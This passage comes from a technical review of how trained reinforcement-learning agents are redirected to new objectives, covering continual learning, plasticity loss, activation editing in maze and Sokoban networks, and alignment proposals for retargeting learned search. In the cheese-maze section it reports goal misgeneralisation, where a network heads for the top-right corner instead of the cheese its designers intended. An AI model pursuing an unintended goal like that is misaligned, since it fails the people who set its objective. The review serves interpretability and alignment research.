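*AgentGarten* presents these figures in its abstract as a substantial gain in learning efficiency, but says in the main text that they are not a direct ratio of sample efficiency. The 2019 agents began with random weights and had to discover through play that objects block sight and that ramps lead upwards. GPT-6 Astra had encountered ramps, walls and hiding places in its training data, so it mainly had to turn that knowledge into accurate movements. The count of games excludes this earlier training.

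Nearly everything else also differed. The original agents chose small movements at every step and received exact positions for the objects in view, while the new ones wrote programs and had to judge distances from images. Taking turns also removed the need to react to an opponent in real time. Using images makes the task harder, but writing programs probably makes it easier. A controlled comparison would vary one of these differences at a time.

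The role of the playbooks is also uncertain. The milestones come from a single recorded run, with no comparison group of agents that played the same number of games without keeping notes. A pretrained agent might occasionally have moved a ramp to a wall without a playbook, especially across varied layouts.

Chi and colleagues also ran four other worlds, changing only the world and a written task file listing the goal, available actions and limits. The agents played four rounds in each world, with one episode per round. Two cars that had to swap ends of a one-lane bridge succeeded in every round, and their time fell from 71 seconds to 41. Two dogs herding four sheep penned three of them in the first round and all four in every later round. A wheel loader moving rocks in a quarry scored 30, 0, 30 and 90.9 out of 100, which shows how much scores can vary from one episode to another.

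These agents took on each new objective from a written description, which the 2019 agents could not take as input. But they carried over nothing they had learned in hide-and-seek, because *AgentGarten* keeps a separate playbook for each world. To test Baker and colleagues' question here, researchers could give one agent a hide-and-seek playbook and another an empty one, then ask both to build a shelter around a cylinder.

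## Agents retrained on one task after another

The hide-and-seek agents each learned only one new task after their original game. Researchers in continual reinforcement learning train the same network on a sequence of tasks, which makes the effects of earlier training easier to see. The tasks usually differ in more than the reward. For example, a simulated robot arm that learns to push a block and then has to close a window has both a new objective and a new object to handle.

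Earlier training can affect later learning in at least four ways. The network may keep features that the new task also needs. Old behaviour may lead the agent away from the new rewards, so that it never collects the experience it needs. The network may lose plasticity, meaning that it becomes harder to train on any task. The agent may also overwrite a useful skill before it reaches the part of the new task that requires it. A poor score could come from any mixture of these effects, so the most informative experiments change one part of the agent at a time.

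### Which parts of an agent are worth keeping

In *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022) trained agents on one robot-arm task and then a second. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to estimate their value. They tested all 100 ordered pairs of ten tasks, including each task followed by itself, with a million training steps per task. Before the second task, they either kept or reset the actor and the critic. SAC normally begins a task with 10,000 steps of random actions, but in some runs the policy learned on the first task chose these actions instead.

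They measured transfer as

(A − B) / (1 − B)

where A is the agent's average success rate over the course of training on the second task, and B is the same average for an agent trained from scratch. If B is 0.5 and A is 0.6, transfer is 0.2.

| Kept from the first task | Average transfer | Pairs helped | Pairs harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 0.20 | 54 | 5 |
| Old policy, for the first 10,000 steps | 0.09 | 28 | 9 |
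| Actor | 0.06 | 30 | 5 |
| All three | 0.35 | 70 | 1 |
| Critic, with all but its output layer frozen | −1.29 | 0 | 100 |

The critic helped most, which is surprising because its estimates are specific to the old reward. But each task had its own output layer, so the second task inherited only the layers beneath it. When both tasks shared one output layer in the critic, the number of harmed pairs rose from 5 to 19. Sharing the actor's output layer raised its transfer from 0.06 to 0.12, so the old values hindered learning more than the old movements did.

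The frozen critic failed on every pair of tasks, even when the second task was the same as the first. Its features were a good starting point only if training could keep changing them, which is consistent with the failure of the River Raid agents with frozen layers.

### When the previous task gets in the way

Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024), in *Reset & Distill*, found much more harm with the same kind of robot arm. They chose 24 tasks that SAC and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) could each learn from scratch within 3 million steps, and ran 780 experiments in which an agent learned one task and then another. Negative transfer was common, generally worse with PPO than with SAC, and depended on the tasks and their order. With SAC, learning a pushing task first did little harm to learning the next task, but pushing tasks were hard to learn after other tasks.

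The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wołczyk and colleagues used a measure that counts faster learning as a benefit. Ahn and colleagues compared success rates after training, on tasks where an agent trained from scratch also succeeds almost every time, so their measure could show harm but almost no benefit. They also trained for three times as long, which gave the agent trained from scratch more time to catch up.

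However, some of the harm was severe. In one sequence, an agent learned to sweep an object into a hole, then to push an object around a wall, then to close a window. Both algorithms failed completely at the wall task, though they could learn it easily from scratch, but did much better at the window task. A network that had lost its general ability to learn should have failed at both, so the failure seems to come from the combination of sweeping and pushing.

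Misdirected exploration is one possible explanation. An agent that still makes sweeping movements may rarely push the object round the wall and so have few successes to learn from. Ahn and colleagues did not test this separately. In the 2022 experiments, letting the old policy act for the first 10,000 steps helped more pairs than it harmed, but the choice of policy became important in longer sequences. Wołczyk and colleagues trained agents on the ten tasks twice over, using elastic weight consolidation, a method that protects weights important to earlier tasks. Transfer was −0.14 whether the agent explored at random or with its most recent policy. It rose to 0.28 when the agent tried all its earlier policies and explored with the one that earned the most reward. Half the tasks in this sequence were repeats, which made it easier to find a suitable old policy.

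*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that task order also mattered in simulated parking. Agents that began with perpendicular parking seemed to have a head start on diagonal parking, while agents that began with parallel parking later had lower success rates at both. The paper suggests that trying to learn parallel parking introduced a bias that made the later tasks harder, but the evidence is limited because each algorithm was run only three to five times.

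### Losing the ability to learn

An agent can become harder to train even when its task stays the same. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) studied agents that overfit their earliest experience and then learn poorly from what follows. They used SAC to train a simulated four-legged robot to run. One agent collected 100 steps of experience and made 100,000 updates on them before normal training began. After almost a million more steps, it still had not recovered.

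Another agent made nine updates per step throughout training and also performed badly. Nikishin and colleagues then gave its stored experience to a newly initialized network, which learned quickly. The trained network had therefore been unable to learn from data that were good enough.

Their remedy was to reset some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals and keep the stored experience. Across a set of control tasks, this raised SAC's typical score from 501 to 656 and raised the score of DrQ, which learns from images, from 569 to 762. Agents usually recovered within a few thousand steps of a reset. Emptying the store as well greatly harmed performance. Nikishin and colleagues suggest that the stored experience acts as a model of the world, so a reset erases the agent's behaviour but not its record of how the environment works. If the objective changed, the rewards in that record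 would be out of date, and someone would have to relabel them, as Sekar and colleagues did for their simulated cheetah.

*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes how researchers have since moved from early overfitting towards causes they can measure inside the network. One cause is inactive units. A typical unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the sum is negative for every input the network receives, the unit always outputs 0, and training has no gradient to change its incoming weights. A second cause is growing weights. An update of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by a tenth, but a weight of 10 by only a thousandth. A third is falling feature rank, meaning the units' outputs become less varied. If 512 units all rise and fall together, the next layer receives only one independent signal.

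In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) observed inactive units in Rainbow, an improved version of the deep Q-network. The agent played five Atari games in a fixed cycle, with 20 million frames per visit. It usually did well on its first visit to a game, then learned more slowly and reached lower scores on later visits. In some games it eventually stopped improving. Rainbow also scored below a hypothetical agent that starts afresh on every visit, whose scores were taken to be Rainbow's first-visit scores repeated each time.

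On the agent's tenth visit to Alien, its network's weights changed only 20% as much as on the first, although the network's errors had grown. The weights of an agent that played only Alien for the same number of frames still changed 75% as much. In the agent that switched games, fewer than 1% of the units in the layers just before the output remained active, but activity did not collapse in the convolutional layers that process the screen image.

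Abbas and colleagues then gave each unit two outputs, one for the positive part of the sum and one for the negative part, so that one of the two is almost always active. The modified agent matched or beat the baseline on all five games. The change restored the agent's ability to learn, but it still forgot each game between visits and had to relearn it.

Loss of plasticity was less consistent when the agent cycled through versions of a single game. The agent lost plasticity in Breakout, but it relearned versions of Freeway faster on later visits and kept its performance in all but one version of Space Invaders. These results match the generally good fine-tuning scores that Rusu and colleagues obtained on such variants.

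In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk with PPO and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change, then got steadily worse. When they kept the friction constant, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. Most of the network's units had become inactive, its weights had grown and its feature rank had fallen. A new objective cannot have caused this collapse, because neither the reward nor the floor had changed.

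A penalty on large weights largely prevented the decline when the friction changed. So did continual backpropagation, which regularly gives random new incoming weights to a few of the least useful units. It sets their outgoing weights to 0 so that the replacement does not disturb what the network already does. In one of Dohare and colleagues' image-recognition networks, it replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates. They conclude that plasticity loss is not inherent in neural networks, and add that it may not appear when there are only a few tasks. Plasticity loss is therefore a less likely explanation for failures after a single change of objective, as in Misère Hex.

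### Why the causes are hard to separate

A reinforcement learning agent produces its own data, so an agent that stops improving may be unable to learn from new experience or may be failing to find any. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) calls this the exploration confounder. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two problems share a cause in one common design. PPO usually controls a robot by drawing each action at random around a preferred value, with spread σ. As training succeeds, σ shrinks and the agent explores less.

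Grieco and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ, and the sharpness of the loss (how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move) grows in proportion to 1/σ². If σ falls to a tenth of its original value, the gradient becomes about ten times as large and the sharpness about a hundred times. Updates of the old size then overshoot. An agent that has settled firmly on one way of acting is therefore less likely to discover a new reward and less able to learn from it steadily. In their experiments, several known remedies worked partly by changing σ. Grieco and colleagues stress that researchers still disagree about the causes of plasticity loss and that most proposed causes have counterexamples.

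Whether a remedy works also depends on the algorithm and the environment. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) took methods that had worked in other settings and tested them on algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from the current policy's experience. Several failed, and some did worse than no remedy, but "regenerative" methods worked consistently. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) added noise to three control tasks. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as the noise in the agent's observations increased. But in the most difficult conditions, unstable value estimates did more damage than a gradual loss of plasticity.

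### Forgetting a skill before it is needed

A network can also remain trainable but lose the skills that were supposed to transfer. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues give an example in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024): a robot that can already pick up objects now has to open a drawer first. At the start of fine-tuning, it encounters only closed drawers. The same weights control both skills, so the updates that teach it to open the drawer also change how it picks things up. By the time it can open the drawer, it can no longer pick up objects.

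One experiment trained an agent on a sequence of four robot-arm tasks, the last two of which it had already mastered. Ordinary fine-tuning worked no better than training from scratch. After 100,000 steps, the agent's success rate on the final task had fallen to 0, although it had not yet reached that task in the new sequence. It later relearned the task with a different solution.

A similar result occurred in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps. The agent had learned to play from the seventh room onwards and then had to play from the beginning. Its success in the seventh room dropped considerably during the roughly 20 million steps it took to get back there.

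The most effective remedy in both cases was behavioural cloning. Here it means storing situations from the earlier training and adding a penalty whenever the new policy's action probabilities in those situations differ from the old policy's. The robot then completed all four tasks in 80% of attempts. Elastic weight consolidation helped less. Its penalty is

Σ F (θ − θ*)²

where θ* is the value of a weight after the earlier training, θ is its current value, and F estimates how strongly the old behaviour depends on it.

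Wołczyk and colleagues fine-tuned a network to play the dungeon game NetHack. The network had first learned by imitating a rule-based program, so this is not a case of end-to-end training. Its performance deteriorated under ordinary fine-tuning, but with kickstarting its score rose from about 5,000 points to over 10,000. Kickstarting also penalises departures from the old policy, but in the situations the agent currently encounters rather than in stored ones. It failed completely in the robot sequence and Montezuma's Revenge because it made the agent imitate the old policy even in the opening stages, where that policy had never been trained.

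### The objective or the optimiser

Resets erase what an agent has learned and behavioural cloning preserves it, but both can help because an agent's old behaviour may be right for part of the new task and wrong for the rest. The robot still needed its ability to pick up objects after it had opened the drawer. In Misère Hex, where the old moves are close to the worst possible, a behavioural cloning penalty would keep the agent playing losing moves.

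Resets help even when the reward is unchanged, which shows that the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, can leave a network unable to learn without any change of objective. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) attributes this to changes in the policy and its value estimates, which alter the data and targets for the next update and make each round of training in effect a new optimisation task. A change of objective adds a larger and more sudden shift. According to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), networks lose less plasticity when tasks change gradually, and blending one task into the next can reduce this loss even if the real change is abrupt.

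When the task has changed, the success of a full reset is harder to interpret because the reset removes inactive units, old values and old habits all at once. Ahn and colleagues provide better evidence by applying four remedies for plasticity loss to the agent that had learned sweeping. None brought its success on the wall task close to a fresh agent's. In the published version, *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they add that methods for increasing positive transfer did not solve the problem either.

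They also tried a design that gives a new network access to the features of an older one. Even when they reset the new network to random weights, it had trouble learning the wall task while it received the old features, but it learned the task once they removed the connection. A network with random weights has not lost plasticity, so the obstacle was what the older network had learned. The test covers only one sequence and one algorithm, and sweeping and pushing differ in more than their rewards, so it does not show that the old objective alone was the cause.

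Ahn and colleagues' own method, Reset & Distill, trains a fresh network on each task. It then uses distillation, training a second network to reproduce the action probabilities of this new expert and, on stored examples, those of the earlier experts. In a task sequence chosen for severe negative transfer, ordinary fine-tuning with SAC left success rates an average of 0.50 below those of agents trained from scratch. Reset & Distill reduced the gap to 0.04. Starting each task with a fresh network avoids the harm earlier training can do, but also gives up any benefit it might have for learning the new task.

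In 2022, Wołczyk and colleagues kept more of the benefit with a method that uses behavioural cloning to protect the actor, leaves the critic free to change and explores with the most successful old policy. On their sequence of 20 tasks, it reached a final success rate of 87% and a transfer score of 0.54. An agent that stored all its old experience and kept training on the old rewards had a success rate of only 9%. Old data are therefore useful for preserving behaviour but can be harmful when used to train the critic.

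### When only the reward keeps changing

A new objective can cause difficulty even without a neural network. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, a review by Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (October 2026), discusses a result by Anand and Precup for agents that store their values in a table. Such an agent has to overwrite its old values to follow a new reward, and if it keeps them, it is less accurate on the new reward.

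The corridor shows why a compromise does not work. Suppose reward A, at the right end, alternates with reward B, at the left end, and the agent stores the average of each action's two values. In cell 2, stepping right is worth 0.81 under both rewards. Stepping left is worth 0 under A and 1 under B, which averages to 0.5, so the agent steps right. In cell 4 it steps left for the same reason. It therefore wanders among the middle cells and never collects either reward.

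Anand and Precup's agent, PT-DQN, adds two estimates. A permanent part changes slowly and captures what the different rewards have in common, and a transient part quickly learns a correction for the current reward. In the corridor, the permanent part could hold the averages. Under A, the transient part would then need to learn only the differences from those averages, such as that stepping right from cell 4 is worth 0.5 more. Anand and Precup tested PT-DQN in a grid world where the rewards for objects changed on a schedule not given to the agent, with no resets in between. Meinert and colleagues regard this as real evidence that an agent can adapt and retain knowledge at the same time, but only partial evidence because the experiments were finite and the schedule was fixed.

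An agent may also retain an old policy but fail to use it when it is needed. Meinert and colleagues distinguish this problem, objective interference, from forgetting. It arises when the same observation calls for different actions under different objectives, as in cell 3 of the corridor. One solution is to give each objective its own output layer and select among the layers using the rewards the agent receives, but the network then grows with every new objective.

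Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, built a grid world called Banyan, in which an agent combines objects to make a goal object described in its input. They varied the layouts, objects and recipes. Agents trained on more varied tasks began a new set of tasks closer to the success rate they had reached on the old set, even when the new recipes required a different order of steps.

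Over ten successive sets of tasks, however, a small amount of variety improved learning, while a large amount hindered it. The agents with the most varied training stopped improving on new tasks but kept improving on old ones they were no longer practising. Their weights were evidently still changing in useful ways, unlike those of the Rainbow agent in Alien. Seth and colleagues found the same pattern with larger networks, other learning algorithms and a physics-based environment.

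Meinert and colleagues propose ten properties for an agent that learns throughout its life, including lasting plasticity, limited memory use and the transfer of skills learned before any reward made them useful. They know of no published test in which one agent has shown all ten.

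## Changing the goal inside a trained network

Retraining redirects an agent by changing its weights, which can take millions of steps and damage useful skills. If a trained network held a separate representation of its goal, an engineer could change that representation without changing the weights. Researchers have looked for such representations in agents that solve mazes or play the puzzle game Sokoban. They could often move a target or change a plan by editing what they found, but they did not give either kind of agent a new kind of objective.

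### Editing activations

A network's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations, the numbers passed between layers, are recomputed from the input at every step. Each layer of a convolutional network produces channels, which are grids of activations that roughly follow the layout of the image. If one channel always has a high value at the goal's location, it may be guiding the agent there, or the match may be a by-product that later layers do not use.

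A causal intervention can separate the two cases. Researchers run the network up to a chosen layer, overwrite some of the activations, and let the remaining layers compute an action from the result. The screen and the weights stay the same, so any change in the action must come from the edit. If the agent then acts as though the goal were somewhere else, the edited activations do influence where it goes.

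Whether a trained network contains a goal that can be edited probably depends on what varied in training. An agent always rewarded at the right end of a corridor only needs to learn to step right. If a visible marker showed the rewarded cell and moved between episodes, the network would have to compute the marker's position, and researchers could look for that position in its activations.

### Moving the cheese in a maze

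Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the trained network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that its designers did not intend.

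Mini and colleagues gathered about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a "decision square". The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. It was more likely to succeed when the cheese was fewer steps from the decision square, and the straight-line distance seemed to matter too. An agent that planned the best route would generally use only the number of steps, so the network may have been responding partly to how close the cheese looked.

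A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each with 16×16 activations. The researchers looked at these activations in mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels with high values around the cheese. To test them, they replaced the 11 channels' activations with ones recorded in another maze. This changed the network's preferred action at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, although they also seem to carry some other information.

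Next, Mini and colleagues chose a destination and set a single activation at the matching point of one channel, number 55, to 5.5. The agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked for every square, they removed the cheese and calculated

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the edited network gives to each move on the shortest route to the square. On 13×13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

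These figures are typical probabilities for one step, and the chance of following a whole route without a mistake is much lower. For a ten-step route, it would be 1.3% if each move had a probability of 0.647, and 2.6% if each had a probability of 0.695. The agent could still arrive after a detour, and some squares were far easier to target than others, so these percentages don't give the share of trips that ended at the chosen square.

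The edits worked best for squares near the route from the agent's starting point at the bottom left to the top-right corner. They also raised P for squares far from this route, but often not enough to get the agent there. When the researchers copied activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right anyway. Placing real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also carry information about the cheese.

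The 11 channels may represent a goal or just the position of an object. Mini and colleagues also recorded the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, and in many mazes it had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the difference did not make the agent more likely to go to the cheese. Both results suggest that the edits mostly changed where the network detected cheese, while the tendency to approach cheese stayed in the weights. If so, editing channel 55 is similar to showing the agent cheese that isn't there.

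### Decoding and editing plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced an agent that plays the game very well without a world model like MuZero's. Its network has three recurrent layers, which keep information from one step to the next, and the agent runs through them three times before each move. It solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move, which suggests that it plans.

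*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes to look for the plans themselves. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a network's activations. For each square of the board, the probe received the 32 activations at that square in one layer and had to predict whether a box would later be pushed off the square, and in which direction. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. For each answer, the probe has a vector w of 32 learned weights, and the answer's score is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. A second probe did the same for the agent's own movements.

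The probes were far more accurate than similar ones given only the picture of the board, so the network had computed much of this information itself. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, sometimes changed after running into an obstacle, and became more accurate when the agent had extra time.

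Researchers can use the same vectors to edit a plan. Adding an answer's vector w to the activations at a square raises that answer's score. If a square had only two activations, 1 and 2, and the vector for "up" were (3, 1), the score for "up" would be 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. Adding the vector would change the activations to 4 and 3, and the score to 3 × 4 + 1 × 3 = 15.

Bush and colleagues tested this on two sets of 200 levels, one for editing the agent's route and one for editing a box's route. Each level had a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used random vectors of similar length.

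| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can make the long one more attractive. The probe vectors succeeded much more often, so the plans clearly influence what the agent does.

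In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tried to change individual moves on a standard set of hard levels. Edits to a box's direction worked in 49.3% of cases on average. This rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without getting the box stuck. They also trained a probe to predict which target would be filled next, which is closer to a goal than a single push is, but editing with that probe worked in only 4.6% of cases.

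When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually made a better plan and followed it. The edits had temporarily changed its route but not its goal of putting the boxes on the targets.

### What the Sokoban network optimises

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the network's plan directly from its channels, without probes. Individual channels stand for individual directions, so a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Small filters extend each route one square at a time, and walls produce negative values that spread back along a blocked route and erase it. When two routes compete, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other. Editing the channels for box and agent movements changed the agent's next action as intended in 88.1% of cases.

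The 2024 study found little evidence that the network compares several plans and picks the best, but reported this with low confidence. The later study did find competition between routes, and it calls the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. The network's criterion for choosing routes differs slightly from its reward. The reward favours shorter solutions by subtracting 0.1 for every step, but the direction channels contain no measure of length. Short routes normally win because they connect first.

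Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this by starting the network with two partly built routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7. The network chose the longer route when both had two squares left to complete, and the shorter route when the longer one had three left and the shorter one had two. The agent's preference for shorter routes comes from how fast the filters extend a route, so an engineer who wanted to change that preference would find no step cost to edit among these channels.

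The rest of the objective is also built into the network. The filters start routes at boxes and targets because training always rewarded putting boxes on targets. Eight channels mainly mark the positions of targets and other objects, so they are the closest equivalent of the cheese channels. Changing them might send a box to a different square, but it would not make the agent try to keep boxes apart.

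### Retargeting a learned search

These experiments bear on a proposal for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, suggests finding the search process inside a trained system and pointing it at a better goal, an approach he calls "Just Retarget the Search". The approach requires the system to have an internal concept of the desired goal, such as what its user intends, and to have developed a general-purpose search that can work towards many different goals. Researchers would then identify both and connect the search to the concept.

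Wentworth acknowledges that either condition could fail. He also expects that researchers would often have to compose the goal from the system's concepts instead of finding it ready-made. They might have to repeat the procedure during training. Researchers would still have to decide which goal to choose, and he does not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

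The main objection in the discussion below Wentworth's post is that the shortcuts that make a search fast may be specific to the original goal. The chess engine Stockfish searches through possible moves using specialised estimates of who is winning. If its goal changed to having as many pawns as possible, those estimates would be little help, and its tables of solved endgames would need recomputing. Wentworth replies that some shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful estimate for any destination. He expects highly general systems to rely on shortcuts like this, and thinks specialised systems pose less of a risk.

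The Misère Hex results support the objection, at least for game-playing agents, because a search with the correct new rules still failed when the old values guided it. Retargeting such a search would mean replacing the values as well as the goal.

Neither of the edited agents clearly meets both of Wentworth's conditions. The maze network has an internal marker for the cheese, but it is sensitive to straight-line distance and tends to head towards the top right, which makes it look less like a general search. The Sokoban network does something close to search, but it is specialised for moving boxes to targets.

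### Moving a target and installing an objective

Sending the maze agent to a new square changes its objective, since a different reward function would score the new behaviour. But these reward functions all reward reaching a square g, and differ only in which square g is. Training had already varied g within the top-right block, so the network had learned to detect g and tended to go there. The edit supplied a different g, much as a goal-conditioned agent receives its goal as an input. It could also lead the agent outside the block where the cheese had been in training, so the network did generalise, though unreliably.

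No choice of g would make the agent stay away from cheese or visit every dead end. For objectives like these, researchers would need to find a part of the network that can represent them and a part that can act on them, and there is little reason to expect training on cheese to produce either. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024) makes the related point that, under Wentworth's proposal, researchers who find where an agent stores its goal must still know how the agent would encode the goal they want.

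*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes a test with more varied goals. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft that rewards many achievements. Linear probes could predict what the agent would collect, make or achieve next, but so could probes that received only its observations. Editing the agent's activations with the probes' vectors did not make it pursue other goals.

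Changing the weights worked better. The researcher fine-tuned copies of the agent on narrower rewards, such as killing cows or making torches, with a penalty on changes to the weights. Copying only the 500 to 50,000 most-changed weights back into the original agent was enough for it to match the fine-tuned copies. When it received the weights for two goals at once, it generally pursued both.

The weights are easy to transplant, but finding them took 50 million steps of training on each new reward. The rewards were also for things the agent already did or things that helped it in the normal game. The post concludes that the agent has adjustable reflexes for particular goals and no general planner that can be given any goal.

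Reinforcement learning can also find the edits. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026), a frozen network controls a team of simulated robots, and a second network learns to change the frozen network's activations as the robots move. Designers give the second network a different reward for each behaviour they want, so they don't need to know how the frozen network would represent that behaviour. However, each new objective requires another round of training.

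## Control agents given a different reward in the same body

Simulated robots allow a cleaner test of a new objective than Atari games or puzzles do, because researchers can keep the robot's body and the physics the same and change only the reward formula. The formula usually combines a few measurements, such as the robot's speed, how upright it is and how much effort it uses, so researchers can easily write dozens of objectives for one body. Several methods now produce agents that take a description of the reward as an input and behave differently when that description changes, while their weights stay the same.

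### Relabelling experience with other rewards

The experience an agent collects under one reward may contain useful information about other rewards. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) tested how much an agent can learn from this information.

The agent always acts to maximise its original reward, but after each step it stores each component of the reward separately. Suppose a step scores 0.8 for speed and −0.5 for effort. With weights of 1 and 0.1, the reward is 0.75. If both weights are 1, it is 0.3. During training, the algorithm uses the original weights for about half of the stored steps it samples and recomputes the reward with other weights for the rest. The policy and the value function receive the chosen weights as an input, so the agent can learn a different behaviour for each set. Hindsight relabelling similarly recomputes the rewards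 of stored steps, but for different goals.

The extra rewards raised scores even on the original objective, by about 10% across 23 control tasks, although the agent collected no additional experience. The gain appeared in a network with 2.5 million parameters but not in one with 0.3 million. In a separate analysis, rewards that correlated less with the original one tended to help more. Performance got much worse when Nauman and colleagues removed the reward input. A network can therefore learn distinct values for several objectives, provided it is large enough and its input specifies which objective applies.

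The next test was whether the trained agents could be redirected to new objectives. A simulated cheetah trained to run as fast as possible had to run at set speeds from 0 to 12, a one-legged hopper had to stand at set heights, and a walking humanoid had to cope with an effort penalty ranging from one-sixteenth to 16 times its usual size. Agents trained under one reward averaged a score of 0.26 on these objectives, while agents that had also learned from relabelled rewards averaged 0.58.

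The gap is large, but it does not measure how much each network had learned. The agent trained under one reward had no input for a new objective, so it could only repeat its old behaviour. Nauman and colleagues call the test zero-shot because they made no further updates, but the relabelling agent had already trained on the alternative rewards, without ever acting to maximise them. The experiment does show that experience gathered for one objective can be enough to learn a fair amount about several others.

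Agents were less steerable the more the requested objective differed from the original. An agent that seldom visits the states another objective requires has little relevant experience to relabel. This may be why the cheetah could learn slower speeds from its own experience, while the cheetah that Sekar and colleagues trained to run forward could not learn to run backward. An agent has to pass through slower speeds to reach its top speed, but it does not have to run backward. Agents that also explored under the alternative rewards, with three times as many steps, did somewhat better on those rewards but worse on the original.

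Fine-tuning gives a better idea of what the networks had learned, because the agent without a reward input can adapt too. Nauman and colleagues used eight simulated humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. They trained agents on one task for a million steps, then fine-tuned them on another for 500,000. The effect of relabelling averaged 5% across 54 pairs of tasks, ranged from −12% to 25%, and was positive in 74% of the pairs.

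The baseline agent trained on the same first task under one reward and was then fine-tuned in the same way. The study therefore measures what relabelling adds to ordinary fine-tuning, but does not show whether either agent learned faster than it would have from scratch. The relabelling agent had also already trained on the second task's reward, an advantage that makes its average gain of 5% look small. Some tasks also differed in their surroundings, with stairs or poles that the agents could not observe, so not every change of task was a change of reward alone.

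### Successor features

Relabelling works only for rewards that the designers have in mind during training. Successor features let an agent evaluate its old policies under a reward that appears later. The corridor agent that counted its future visits to each cell used the simplest version. Barreto and colleagues generalise it by describing each step with a list of features, φ, such as whether the agent picked up a certain kind of object. The reward is a weighted sum of these features:

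r = w · φ

Here w is a list of weights, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The successor features of an action are the discounted features the agent expects to encounter if it takes the action and then follows a particular policy:

ψ(s, a) = E[ φ₁ + γ φ₂ + γ² φ₃ + … ]

where φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the features of the coming steps. The value of the action is then

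Q(s, a) = E[ w · φ₁ + γ w · φ₂ + γ² w · φ₃ + … ] = w · ψ(s, a)

The weights can move outside the sum because they are the same at every step. They contain everything specific to the objective, while ψ depends only on the environment and the policy. The successor features also satisfy a Bellman equation,

ψ(s, a) = E[ φ + γ ψ(s′, a′) ]

so an agent can learn them with the usual algorithms, using the features in place of the reward. When the objective changes, an engineer can supply the new weights, or the agent can estimate them from examples of the new reward. Multiplying them by ψ gives the value of the old policy under the new reward without any further practice.

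### Combining old policies

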